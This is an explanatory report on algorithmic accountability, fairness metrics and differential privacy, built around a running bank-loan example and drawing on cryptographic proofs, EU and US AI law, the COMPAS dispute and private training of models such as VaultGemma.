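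Accountability has no formula, but researchers have formalised the related concept of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a committee of 11 refuses a loan by six votes to five, any one of the six could have reversed the result, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to nothing, five others would have to switch before one member's vote mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. Blame is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they knew at the time.

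The definition could help a forum divide fault between the firm that built a model and the officer who relied on it. But it requires a causal account of how the decision came about, which people may dispute. It also doesn't create a forum. Each of the 11 committee members has a responsibility of 1/6 whether or not anybody can question them.

### Does accountability need transparency?

NIST states that "Accountability presupposes transparency". This is nearly right on Bovens's analysis, because a forum can't ask about conduct it knows nothing about. But Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing a system's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding its owner to account.

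Their first argument against sufficiency is that even if the bank publishes its rule, a refused applicant can't tell whether the bank used that rule on her. An employee could have singled her out. Reading the code wouldn't help her, because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and in machine learning the code may show only the training method and not the resulting rule. Some systems also change after every decision, so a published version may be out of date before anyone reads it.

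Publishing a program's code does even less to show that its decisions were fair when they depend on chance. The US State Department awards about 50,000 visas a year through a lottery, and some applicants suspect that it favours people whom the government likes. Kroll and colleagues point out that publishing the lottery program would not resolve this suspicion. The program appears to take its random numbers from the computer it runs on, so running it again would produce different winners. An official could also run it many times and keep the result they preferred.

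Decision-makers often have good reasons to keep their rules secret. Tax cheats would benefit from knowing which entries on a return trigger an audit. A bank's applicants might adjust what the scorecard measures instead of improving their finances, and the bank's records contain other people's private data. Kroll and colleagues therefore ask what a decision-maker could prove while keeping its rule secret.

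### Sealing the rule

They use two tools from cryptography. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The bank takes the file containing its scorecard, adds a long random number as a key, and puts both through a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters:

commitment = H(scorecard, key)

Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to find a different file and key that give the same string. The bank can therefore publish the string without revealing the scorecard. If a court later orders the bank to produce the scorecard and the key, anyone can recompute the string and check whether the bank has changed even one point. If the bank hashed the scorecard without a key, a competitor could run the hash function on every plausible scorecard until one matched, because scorecards are so small.

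A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In a common example, you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. To prove that they differ, you let him hide them behind his back, swap them or not, and show them again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and you would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Your friend is eventually convinced that the balls differ, but he doesn't learn which one is red. Cryptographers can build such proofs about how any program ran.

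For the bank, the scheme would go like this:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its scorecard, in a newspaper for example, so that everyone can verify the date.
2. When someone applies, the bank makes a second commitment, to the facts it used about that person, and a third, to its decision.
3. The bank issues a zero-knowledge proof that the scorecard in the first envelope, applied to the facts in the second, gives the decision in the third.
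4. The applicant, or anybody else, checks the proof and confirms that it refers to the commitment in the newspaper.
5. If there is a dispute, a court can order the bank to open the envelopes.

Commitments alone are not enough, because the bank could commit to meaningless data and then claim to have lost the key needed to reveal it. A court could assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence, but it would not know what the bank had done. The proof in the third step guards against meaningless data, because the bank can produce the proof only if the committed contents are consistent with one another.

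A lottery program can derive all its random choices from a single starting number, or *seed*. Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing the seed from several sources, such as a public draw, a number the agency sealed in advance, and the applicant's identifier. No single party can then steer the result, and anyone who later obtains the seed can repeat the draw exactly.

### What the proof leaves out

The scheme establishes that the bank fixed its rule before it knew who would apply and used the same rule for everyone, which Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*. It can also establish some facts about the rule itself, such as that an applicant's result would have been the same if the record had given the opposite sex.

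The proof doesn't show that the rule is a good one. If the scorecard gave three points to everyone in group A and none to anyone in group B, the bank could still seal it, apply it faithfully and prove to every applicant that it had done so. Kroll and colleagues say explicitly that sound policy is a separate problem. The proof also doesn't show that the facts in the second envelope are true. If a clerk mixed up two customers and recorded missed payments for the wrong one, the bank could correctly prove that it had applied the scorecard to the mistaken record. An applicant would catch the mistake only if the bank let her see her own record.

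If a loan officer overrules the scorecard and the bank has to commit to the final decision, the envelopes no longer match and the bank cannot produce a valid proof. The scheme would expose the kind of selective overruling that worried Selbst and colleagues. A bank could avoid this by committing only to the scorecard's recommendation, so a regulator would have to specify which decision goes into the third envelope.

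The rule does not have to be simple for the scheme to work. In principle, the first envelope could hold a neural network that nobody understands, and the proof would be just as convincing. So an institution can give strong evidence about its conduct even if the public never sees the rule and nobody can understand it.

This also settles most of the disagreement with NIST. The people who hold the bank to account need some information, and the commitments and proofs are part of it. But the rule itself can stay secret until a court needs it, and even then the court may be the only one to see it. Accountability presupposes that the right forum can find out enough, whereas NIST defines transparency by what is available to the people who interact with a system. The proofs are only evidence, so they don't produce accountability in Bovens's sense unless some body can question the bank and impose consequences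 for what it did.

Cryptographers have worked on several versions of the problem. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) show how someone can commit to hidden rules for an activity such as an auction, and then run it so that participants can verify the outcome without a trusted third party. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* deals with an even harder case, in which a government follows secret rules about access to secret data. It proposes a record system that lets the public check that each record obeys the rules and that officials have not backdated anything.

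Machine learning raises the further question of where the rule came from. The bank might want to prove that it obtained its model by running a stated training procedure on a stated set of records. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes proofs of this kind for logistic regression, a fairly simple method that converts a weighted sum into a probability. According to the summary, producing the proofs takes a lot of extra computation, and the method has yet to be scaled up to more complicated models. It could easily handle a scorecard, but a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would be much harder, so for now the method is most practical for models that people could also simply read.

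### What the law demands

Legislators use the same words, and attach quite different duties to them.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which has "transparency" in its title, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The company that provides such a system must supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known limitations. It must also design the system to be transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article therefore combines both meanings of transparency, but it benefits the bank that buys a loan model and not the person applying for the loan.

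These duties do not yet apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and the other uses on the same list. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date. A system already in use by then will fall under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that keeps using its old model without significant design changes may not have to comply with Article 13 for years.

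Transparency has a third meaning in Article 50 of the Act, where the "transparency obligations" require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes. Legal 500 reports that these obligations have applied since August 2026. A company can meet the first one by having its chatbot say that it is a chatbot, without revealing anything else.

Under Article 86 of the Act, anyone seriously affected by a high-risk system's output, such as the applicant, can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer has to explain the decision but doesn't have to give a full account of the model. Article 86 appears to have applied since the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article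 86 is in the ninth chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a bank could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027.

**The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling** (case C-203/22) gives applicants a similar right under an older law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

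The Court thus distinguished disclosure from explanation and decided that the customer was owed an explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to asking for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, a question that Barceló and colleagues proved to be much harder to answer for neural networks than for scorecards. A lender with a complicated model may therefore struggle to give a reliable answer, although the ruling does not forbid such a model.

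A company that claims trade secrets must still show the disputed information to a court or a data-protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This is close to the arrangement Kroll and colleagues had in mind, in which an oversight body examines the information in private.

**The American state laws** cover a different kind of company, developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the payments-industry news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks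 and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. An auditor comes much closer to Bovens's forum than a reader of a published framework does, because the auditor can question the company.

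| Law | Disclosure | Explanation of a decision | Independent audit | Understandable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, to the deployer | No | No | Partly: deployers must be able to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, to the person affected | No | No |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | To a court or authority, if the company claims a trade secret | Yes, to the person affected | No | No |
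| California, SB 53 | Yes, to the public and the state | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, to the public and the state | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, to the public and the state | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |

None of these laws requires the bank to choose its scorecard over a neural network. Article 13 comes closest, but its effect depends heavily on what "interpret" turns out to mean. If an officer only needs to know that a score of 0.8 means four in five such borrowers repaid, good instructions will be enough for almost any model. If the officer has to know how the model arrived at 0.8, many models now on sale would probably fail.

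## How is fairness defined, and what do the formulas leave out?

An applicant refused by a bank can't learn from an explanation of that decision how the bank treated everybody else. To find out, someone has to choose what to compare and then compare it across many decisions. A *fairness metric* is a formula for such a comparison. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of these definitions, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complain that the field's rapid growth made its terminology "wildly inconsistent". One formula often has several names, so it is safest to identify a metric by its formula.

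In what follows, A is an applicant's group, Y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the model approves her and 0 if it refuses. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the model approves. The vertical bar can be read as "among".

### Comparing groups

*Demographic parity* requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The formula doesn't include Y, so it doesn't take into account who would repay. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), an early machine-learning paper on the idea, looked for accurate models whose predictions are independent of a given yes/no attribute. Other writers call this criterion statistical parity or equal acceptance rates. A looser version, which some researchers link to the "80% rule" in legal writing, allows a gap as long as one group's approval rate is at least 80% of the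 other's.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a bank could meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as the percentages matched. This needn't be deliberate. It can happen simply because the bank has few records from group B. They propose *equalized odds* instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

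The model must have the same *true positive rate* for each group, which is the share it approves of the people who would repay. It must also have the same *false positive rate* for each group, which is the share it approves of the people who would not repay. A weaker version from the same paper, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true positive rates.

*Predictive parity* looks at the approved applicants and asks how many of them repay:

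P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

This share is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. If it is the same in both groups, an approval is equally good evidence of repayment whichever group the applicant comes from. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) set out the formal definition for risk scores. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Linn on educational tests, which introduced the criterion without recommending it.

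### Fairness to one person

A group average can look right while the bank treats individuals arbitrarily. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore start from pairs of people. *Individual fairness* means treating similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 for how much they differ in ways that matter to the loan. M(x) gives x's probability of each decision, since the model may include a random draw. D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities, which for a yes/no decision is the gap between the two applicants' probabilities of approval. The requirement that D be no larger than d is called a Lipschitz condition, and it limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

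The condition can rule out a simple cutoff score. Suppose everyone agrees that the bank's ten-point scorecard captures the relevant differences between applicants, with each point counting as a distance of 0.1. The bank approves people with six points and refuses people with five. Two such applicants are only 0.1 apart, but their chances of approval differ by 1, so the cutoff violates the condition. To satisfy it, the bank would have to run something like a lottery, with a 50% chance of approval for someone with five points and 60% for someone with six.

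Finding d is hard, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to such a measure is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect that a regulator might impose d or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public. People who disagree about whether home ownership should count will also disagree about d.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare an applicant with herself. The decision is fair to her if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group:

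P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the other facts on record about her, and U for background factors that the bank can't observe and that her group does not affect, such as how careful she is with money. In this formula, y is a possible decision. The notation A←a′ means changing her group to a′ and letting the consequences follow. The calculation has three steps:

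1. Estimate U from what the bank knows about her.
2. Change her group in a *causal model*, a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on the others.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on her group, such as her employment, and run the loan model on the result.

Kusner and colleagues imagine a prejudiced employer who won't hire members of one group. A qualified person from that group is out of work, so she is more likely to default on a loan. She would have had the job if she had belonged to the other group. A loan model that relies on employment would treat her differently in the two cases, so it is counterfactually unfair even if it predicts her default correctly. Equalized odds, by contrast, always permits a perfect prediction.

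The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only facts that the protected attribute does not affect. But someone has to supply the causal model, and two people with different models can reach opposite verdicts about the same decision. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. For example, the formula does not specify whether a woman would have grown up in the same neighbourhood and gone to the same school if she had belonged to another ethnic group.

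### The same model, fair and unfair

A model can be fair by one group metric and unfair by another on the same facts. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply to the bank, and 600 in group A and 300 in group B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 480 | 240 |
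| Would not repay and get a loan | 80 | 140 |
| All approvals | 560 (56%) | 380 (38%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 85.7% | 63.2% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, and the model classifies 80% of each group correctly. Demographic parity and predictive parity both fail. The 80% rule fails too, because one group's selection rate (38%) is 68% of the other's (56%).

Suppose the bank raises group B's approvals to 560 to achieve demographic parity. It must then approve 180 of the 620 people it had refused, only 60 of whom would repay. If it has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, it must pick at random, and about 163 of the 180 will not repay. Even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would fail demographic parity, since it would approve 60% of one group and 30% of the other. Hardt and colleagues also make this objection, and in their experiments with credit scores demographic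 parity cost the lender more than their own criteria did.

Predictive parity conflicts with equalized odds for a reason that Chouldechova expressed in one equation. Let p be a group's *base rate*, here the share of its applicants who would repay, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Out of N applicants, the model correctly approves TPR × p × N people and wrongly approves FPR × (1 − p) × N. The ratio of wrong approvals to correct ones is therefore

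FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p)

PPV is the share of approvals that are correct, so the same ratio is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova writes 1 − FNR in place of TPR, where FNR is the share of people who don't get a loan among those who would repay. For group A, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2, which matches the left-hand side.

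If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, the equation gives them different false positive rates. So when base rates differ, predictive parity and equalized odds cannot both hold, except in extreme cases such as a model that never approves anyone who would default.

By the same equation, the bank could raise group B's PPV to 85.7% while still approving 80% of those who would repay only if it cut the group's false positive rate from 20% to 5.7%, or from 140 wrong approvals to 40. That would require a much better model for group B, and the group would receive 280 loans rather than 380. If the bank kept the 140 wrong approvals, it would need 840 correct ones to reach the same PPV, but only 300 people in the group would repay.

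Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for models that return a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups:* of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class:* people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
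- *Balance for the negative class:* people who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The loan example shows why. With calibrated scores, the average score must be 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B. Call the average score r for people who would repay and s for people who would not, in both groups. Then

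0.6r + 0.4s = 0.6

0.3r + 0.7s = 0.3

Doubling the second line and subtracting the first gives s = 0, and therefore r = 1. Everyone who would repay must have a score of 1, and everyone else must have 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can be approximately met only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to loan officers who estimate the chances by hand.

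### The argument over COMPAS

These theorems came out of a public dispute about the COMPAS score that US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company that makes COMPAS replied that the score satisfied predictive parity.

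Chouldechova checked both claims on data about 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and both were right. At the usual cutoffs, people with a high-risk rating reoffended at about the same rate whether they were Black or white, but the error rates differed. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so with predictive parity some gap in the error rates was unavoidable. ("Positive" here means reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant, whereas at the bank it is a loan to someone who won't repay.)

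The gap that the theorem makes unavoidable can still cause harm. If judges give the longest permitted sentence to everyone rated high-risk and the shortest to everyone else, the average extra sentence for Black defendants who would not reoffend is the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Criminal history doesn't fully account for the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

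A court could equalise the false positive rates and keep predictive parity, but the score would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

### Why deleting the protected attribute doesn't work

Kusner and colleagues define *fairness through unawareness* as the standard that an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use any protected attribute. A bank accused of discrimination could cite this standard if its model never sees which group an applicant belongs to. The standard is easy to check, but meeting it doesn't guarantee fairness by any of the metrics above. The loan model in the table could have produced the same decisions without a column for group.

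Other inputs, which Hardt and colleagues call *redundant encodings*, can stand in for the missing one. A single strong proxy, such as a neighbourhood where nearly everyone belongs to one group, is fairly easy to spot, but many weak ones are harder to find. Suppose the bank has 100 yes/no facts about each customer, each true of 55% of group A and 45% of group B, and unrelated to one another within a group. Any one fact identifies a customer's group only 55% of the time. A program that guesses group A when more than 50 of the answers are yes is right about 84% of the time. If group membership helps to predict repayment, a model trained on those facts can learn to use the number of yeses without anyone intending it.

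Leaving out the protected attribute can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other people. An insurer that looks only at car colour will charge them too much, but if it also knows their race, it can learn that a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in their case. In this example, a simple linear model is counterfactually fair when trained in the ordinary way on both colour and race, but not when trained on colour alone.

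A bank that never records which group its customers belong to can't compute any of the group metrics. Hardt and colleagues' method for achieving equalized odds also requires each customer's group at the time of the decision, because it sets a separate threshold for each group and may randomize some decisions. An obvious objection is that the bank then openly applies different standards to different groups. Whether that is worse than unequal error rates is a moral and legal question.

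### What no formula settles

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict between fairness metrics. One option is to ask the public which metric to use. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 85 people read about a system that predicts cancer in two racial groups and rate the fairness of several versions. Participants preferred a system that was equally accurate for both groups when models trained separately on each group did equally well, or when participants had no information about those models. When one group's model did better than the other's, participants often preferred a system that kept the difference.

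These results are hard to turn into a rule. In one question, the choices included 88% accuracy for both groups, or 88% for one and 78% for the other. The second choice is worse for one group and no better for the other, so a preference for it may reflect what people expect more than what is fair. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the amount of training data affected the ratings. The participants came from a university's mailing lists and student housing and from online data-science groups, so their views may not represent those of the patients.

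Whether a decision rule counts as fair can depend on which groups are compared. Suppose a bank approves every man in group A and every woman in group B, and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, it approves exactly half of the men, half of the women, half of group A and half of group B. Demographic parity holds for sex and for group, yet no woman in group A can get a loan. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) call this problem gerrymandering in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Checking every combination of attributes would catch this case, but with enough attributes, some combinations will contain too few people to measure an error rate.

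**The recorded outcomes may be biased.** Equalized odds and predictive parity both treat the recorded outcome, Y, as the truth. In the COMPAS data, Y records whether the authorities caught someone reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people who reoffended may be recorded as not having done so. If the police catch a larger share of offenders from one group than from another, the measured error rates may mislead. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise a similar doubt about the SAT, a US college entrance test. Large studies found that it predicted higher university grades for Black students than they went on to receive. This could mean that the test was biased in their favour, but it could also mean that the grades were more biased against them than the test was.

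Suppose the bank charges group B high interest rates, which push into default 100 people who would have repaid on group A's terms. These 100 are counted among the 700 who would not repay. If the model refuses 80 of them, all 80 refusals count as correct under equalized odds. The bank's records show repayment only for people it lent to, so it can calculate the PPV from those records but has to estimate the true and false positive rates.

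Fairness metrics compare how people fare under a decision that someone has already chosen to make. They don't measure whether the decision serves a good purpose or whether a model should make it. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. Predictive parity is undefined in this case because there are no approved applicants.

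### Language models

If the bank gives applicants' letters to a large language model and asks for a yes or no, the metrics apply as before. They are harder to apply when the model writes free text, because there may be no correct answer to use as Y and no single output to count as an approval.

Binkyte and colleagues propose a version for this case, in which changing "he" to "she" in a request for a recommendation letter should produce a letter with an equivalent meaning, apart from differences relevant to the task. This has the same difficulty as Dwork and colleagues' d, since somebody must decide when two letters are equivalent and which differences are legitimate. Identical treatment also isn't always right. Binkyte and colleagues mention the criticism of Google's Gemini, in which efforts to increase diversity led to historically inaccurate output.

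The swap is also a weaker test than counterfactual fairness. It changes only one word of the request, whereas Kusner and colleagues would also change whatever follows from a person's sex, such as a career break in her employment history. A model could pass the swap test and still mark people down for career breaks.

### Exact definitions without agreement

Researchers on educational testing worked on many of the same problems half a century ago. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Darlington described a version of demographic parity in 1971, Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Petersen and Novick considered equalized odds in 1976. Darlington also proved that two earlier criteria conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. Kleinberg and colleagues found much the same exceptions 45 years later. Work on such formulas largely stopped after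 1976. Looking back in 2001, Cole found the results disappointing because the field had never agreed on how to decide whether a test was fair.

Fairness therefore has many exact definitions but no agreed one. ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS disagreed about which errors mattered, but because both used exact definitions, a third party could check their calculations and prove that no imperfect score of the usual kind would satisfy them both. Nobody can do this when people call a system "trustworthy" without saying how they would measure it.

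None of these metrics requires anyone to look inside the model, so they can be used even when it is secret or too complicated to follow. For the group metrics, an auditor needs only each applicant's group, the decision and the outcome. Individual fairness requires a way to run the model and an agreed measure d of how similar two applicants are. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of the applicants' circumstances.

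However, measuring from outside doesn't reveal what caused a disparity. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical statistics but have different causes, which would lead people to judge their fairness differently. An auditor who finds that the bank approves 56% of one group and 38% of the other can't tell from those figures whether the gap began with the bank, with employers or somewhere else.

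## How is privacy defined, and what does the guarantee cover?

A trained model can reveal facts about the people in its training data. For example, the bank might build a second model to predict how much of a bad debt it will recover, and train it only on customers who have defaulted. Anyone who can tell that a customer's record was in the training data then knows that she defaulted, even though the model contains no names.

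*Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in the training data. A simple attack exploits the fact that models often predict more accurately for the examples they were trained on. An attacker who already knows a customer's details and how much she eventually repaid can run the details through the model and check whether the prediction is unusually accurate. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, also describes attacks that reconstruct parts of the training data, and notes that explanations can reveal whether a record was in the training data too.

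Deleting names from the records doesn't solve the problem. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, describes how Latanya Sweeney matched medical records without names to a public voter list in 1997, using sex, postcode and date of birth. She identified the governor of Massachusetts, among others. Those three facts together are enough to identify 87% of people in the US. Whether a fact identifies someone depends on what else an attacker knows, and the bank can't list that in advance.

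### The definition

Differential privacy doesn't require deciding which facts are identifying. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the true answers to questions about a database. The amount of noise depends on how much one person's data could change the answer.

Call two datasets *neighbouring* if they differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M, such as a way of training a model, is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible results,

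P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D₂) ∈ S)

So adding or removing one customer can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. The factor is about 1.1 when ε (epsilon) is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. At ε = 0 the data could have no effect on the result, so the result would be perfectly private but useless.

Suppose the bank publishes the number of its customers in default. One customer can change this count by at most 1, so the bank can satisfy the definition by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published figure is off by 1 on average, whether 500 customers are in default or 500,000. The same privacy guarantee therefore causes a much smaller relative error in statistics about large groups than in statistics about small ones.

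The privacy losses from separate releases add up. If the bank publishes ten statistics at ε = 0.1 each, the total ε is at most 1. However, further analysis of a published result cannot weaken the guarantee unless it goes back to the original data, even if it combines the result with other sources such as a voter list.

### A survey with two coins

*Randomized response*, an old survey method, satisfies the definition. Suppose the bank asks customers whether they have ever hidden a debt on a loan application. Each customer flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

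A customer who has hidden a debt says yes with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same is true for the answer no. So e<sup>ε</sup> = 3, which makes ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The bank can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If p is the true share, the share who say yes should be

3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

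If 40% say yes, then p/2 = 0.15, and the bank estimates that 30% have hidden a debt.

The bank learns much less about any one customer. Before she answers, the chance that she has hidden a debt is 30%, and after she answers yes, it is 56%. The odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a threefold increase, which is the most that this ε permits. The bank needs about 4.6 times as many customers to get the same precision as it would if everyone told the truth.

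In this survey the bank never sees the true answers, so customers don't have to trust it. Near and Darais call this the local model. In the more common central model, the bank holds the true data and adds noise only to what it releases. The central model needs far less noise, but it doesn't protect customers if the bank misuses the true data or someone steals it.

### The limit on an attacker

The definition also limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker studies a result and has to say whether a certain customer's record was in the data. Let S be all the results that would lead him to say yes. His false positive rate is the probability of a result in S when her record is absent, and his true positive rate is the probability of one when it is present. The definition therefore says that

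true positive rate ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × false positive rate

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) notes that the definition is equivalent to a statement about hypothesis tests, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a person was in the data. With ε = ln 3, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of the people who weren't in the data (the false positive rate) can detect at most 3% of those who were (the true positive rate).

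The limit holds for any method of attack and any amount of computing power, even if the attacker knows all the other records. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the standard analysis, in which the attacker has full copies of both neighbouring datasets and only has to guess which one the developer used.

But the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 2 the limit in this example is 7.4%, and at ε = 5 the formula gives 148%, which rules out nothing. Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but many organisations have used values between 1 and 20. Such values may still give useful protection in practice, because the formula describes the worst case and real attackers may be much less successful.

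### Training a model privately

Ordinary training goes through the data in batches. For each example in a batch, the program computes a *gradient*, which says how to adjust the model's numbers to reduce the error on that example, and then it applies the average adjustment. The usual private version, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), changes this as follows:

1. Choose each batch at random.
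2. Compute every example's gradient separately, and *clip* it by shrinking any gradient that is longer than a set limit. A very unusual customer then can't pull the model further than the limit allows.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and adjust the model.
4. Work out the privacy cost of this round, combine it with the cost of the earlier rounds, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

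The noise normally follows a bell curve, and noise of this kind doesn't quite satisfy the definition above, so developers use a looser version that adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. δ has to be very small, because a procedure that picked one of the bank's n customers at random and published her whole file would satisfy the looser version with δ = 1/n.

### What private training costs

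Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion adjustable numbers, was the largest open model trained privately from the start when it came out in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
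|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In a Google post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that VaultGemma is about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older training data and recipe. Private training used very large batches, with about 518,000 passages in each of 100,000 rounds. The noise affects the average less when the batch is larger.

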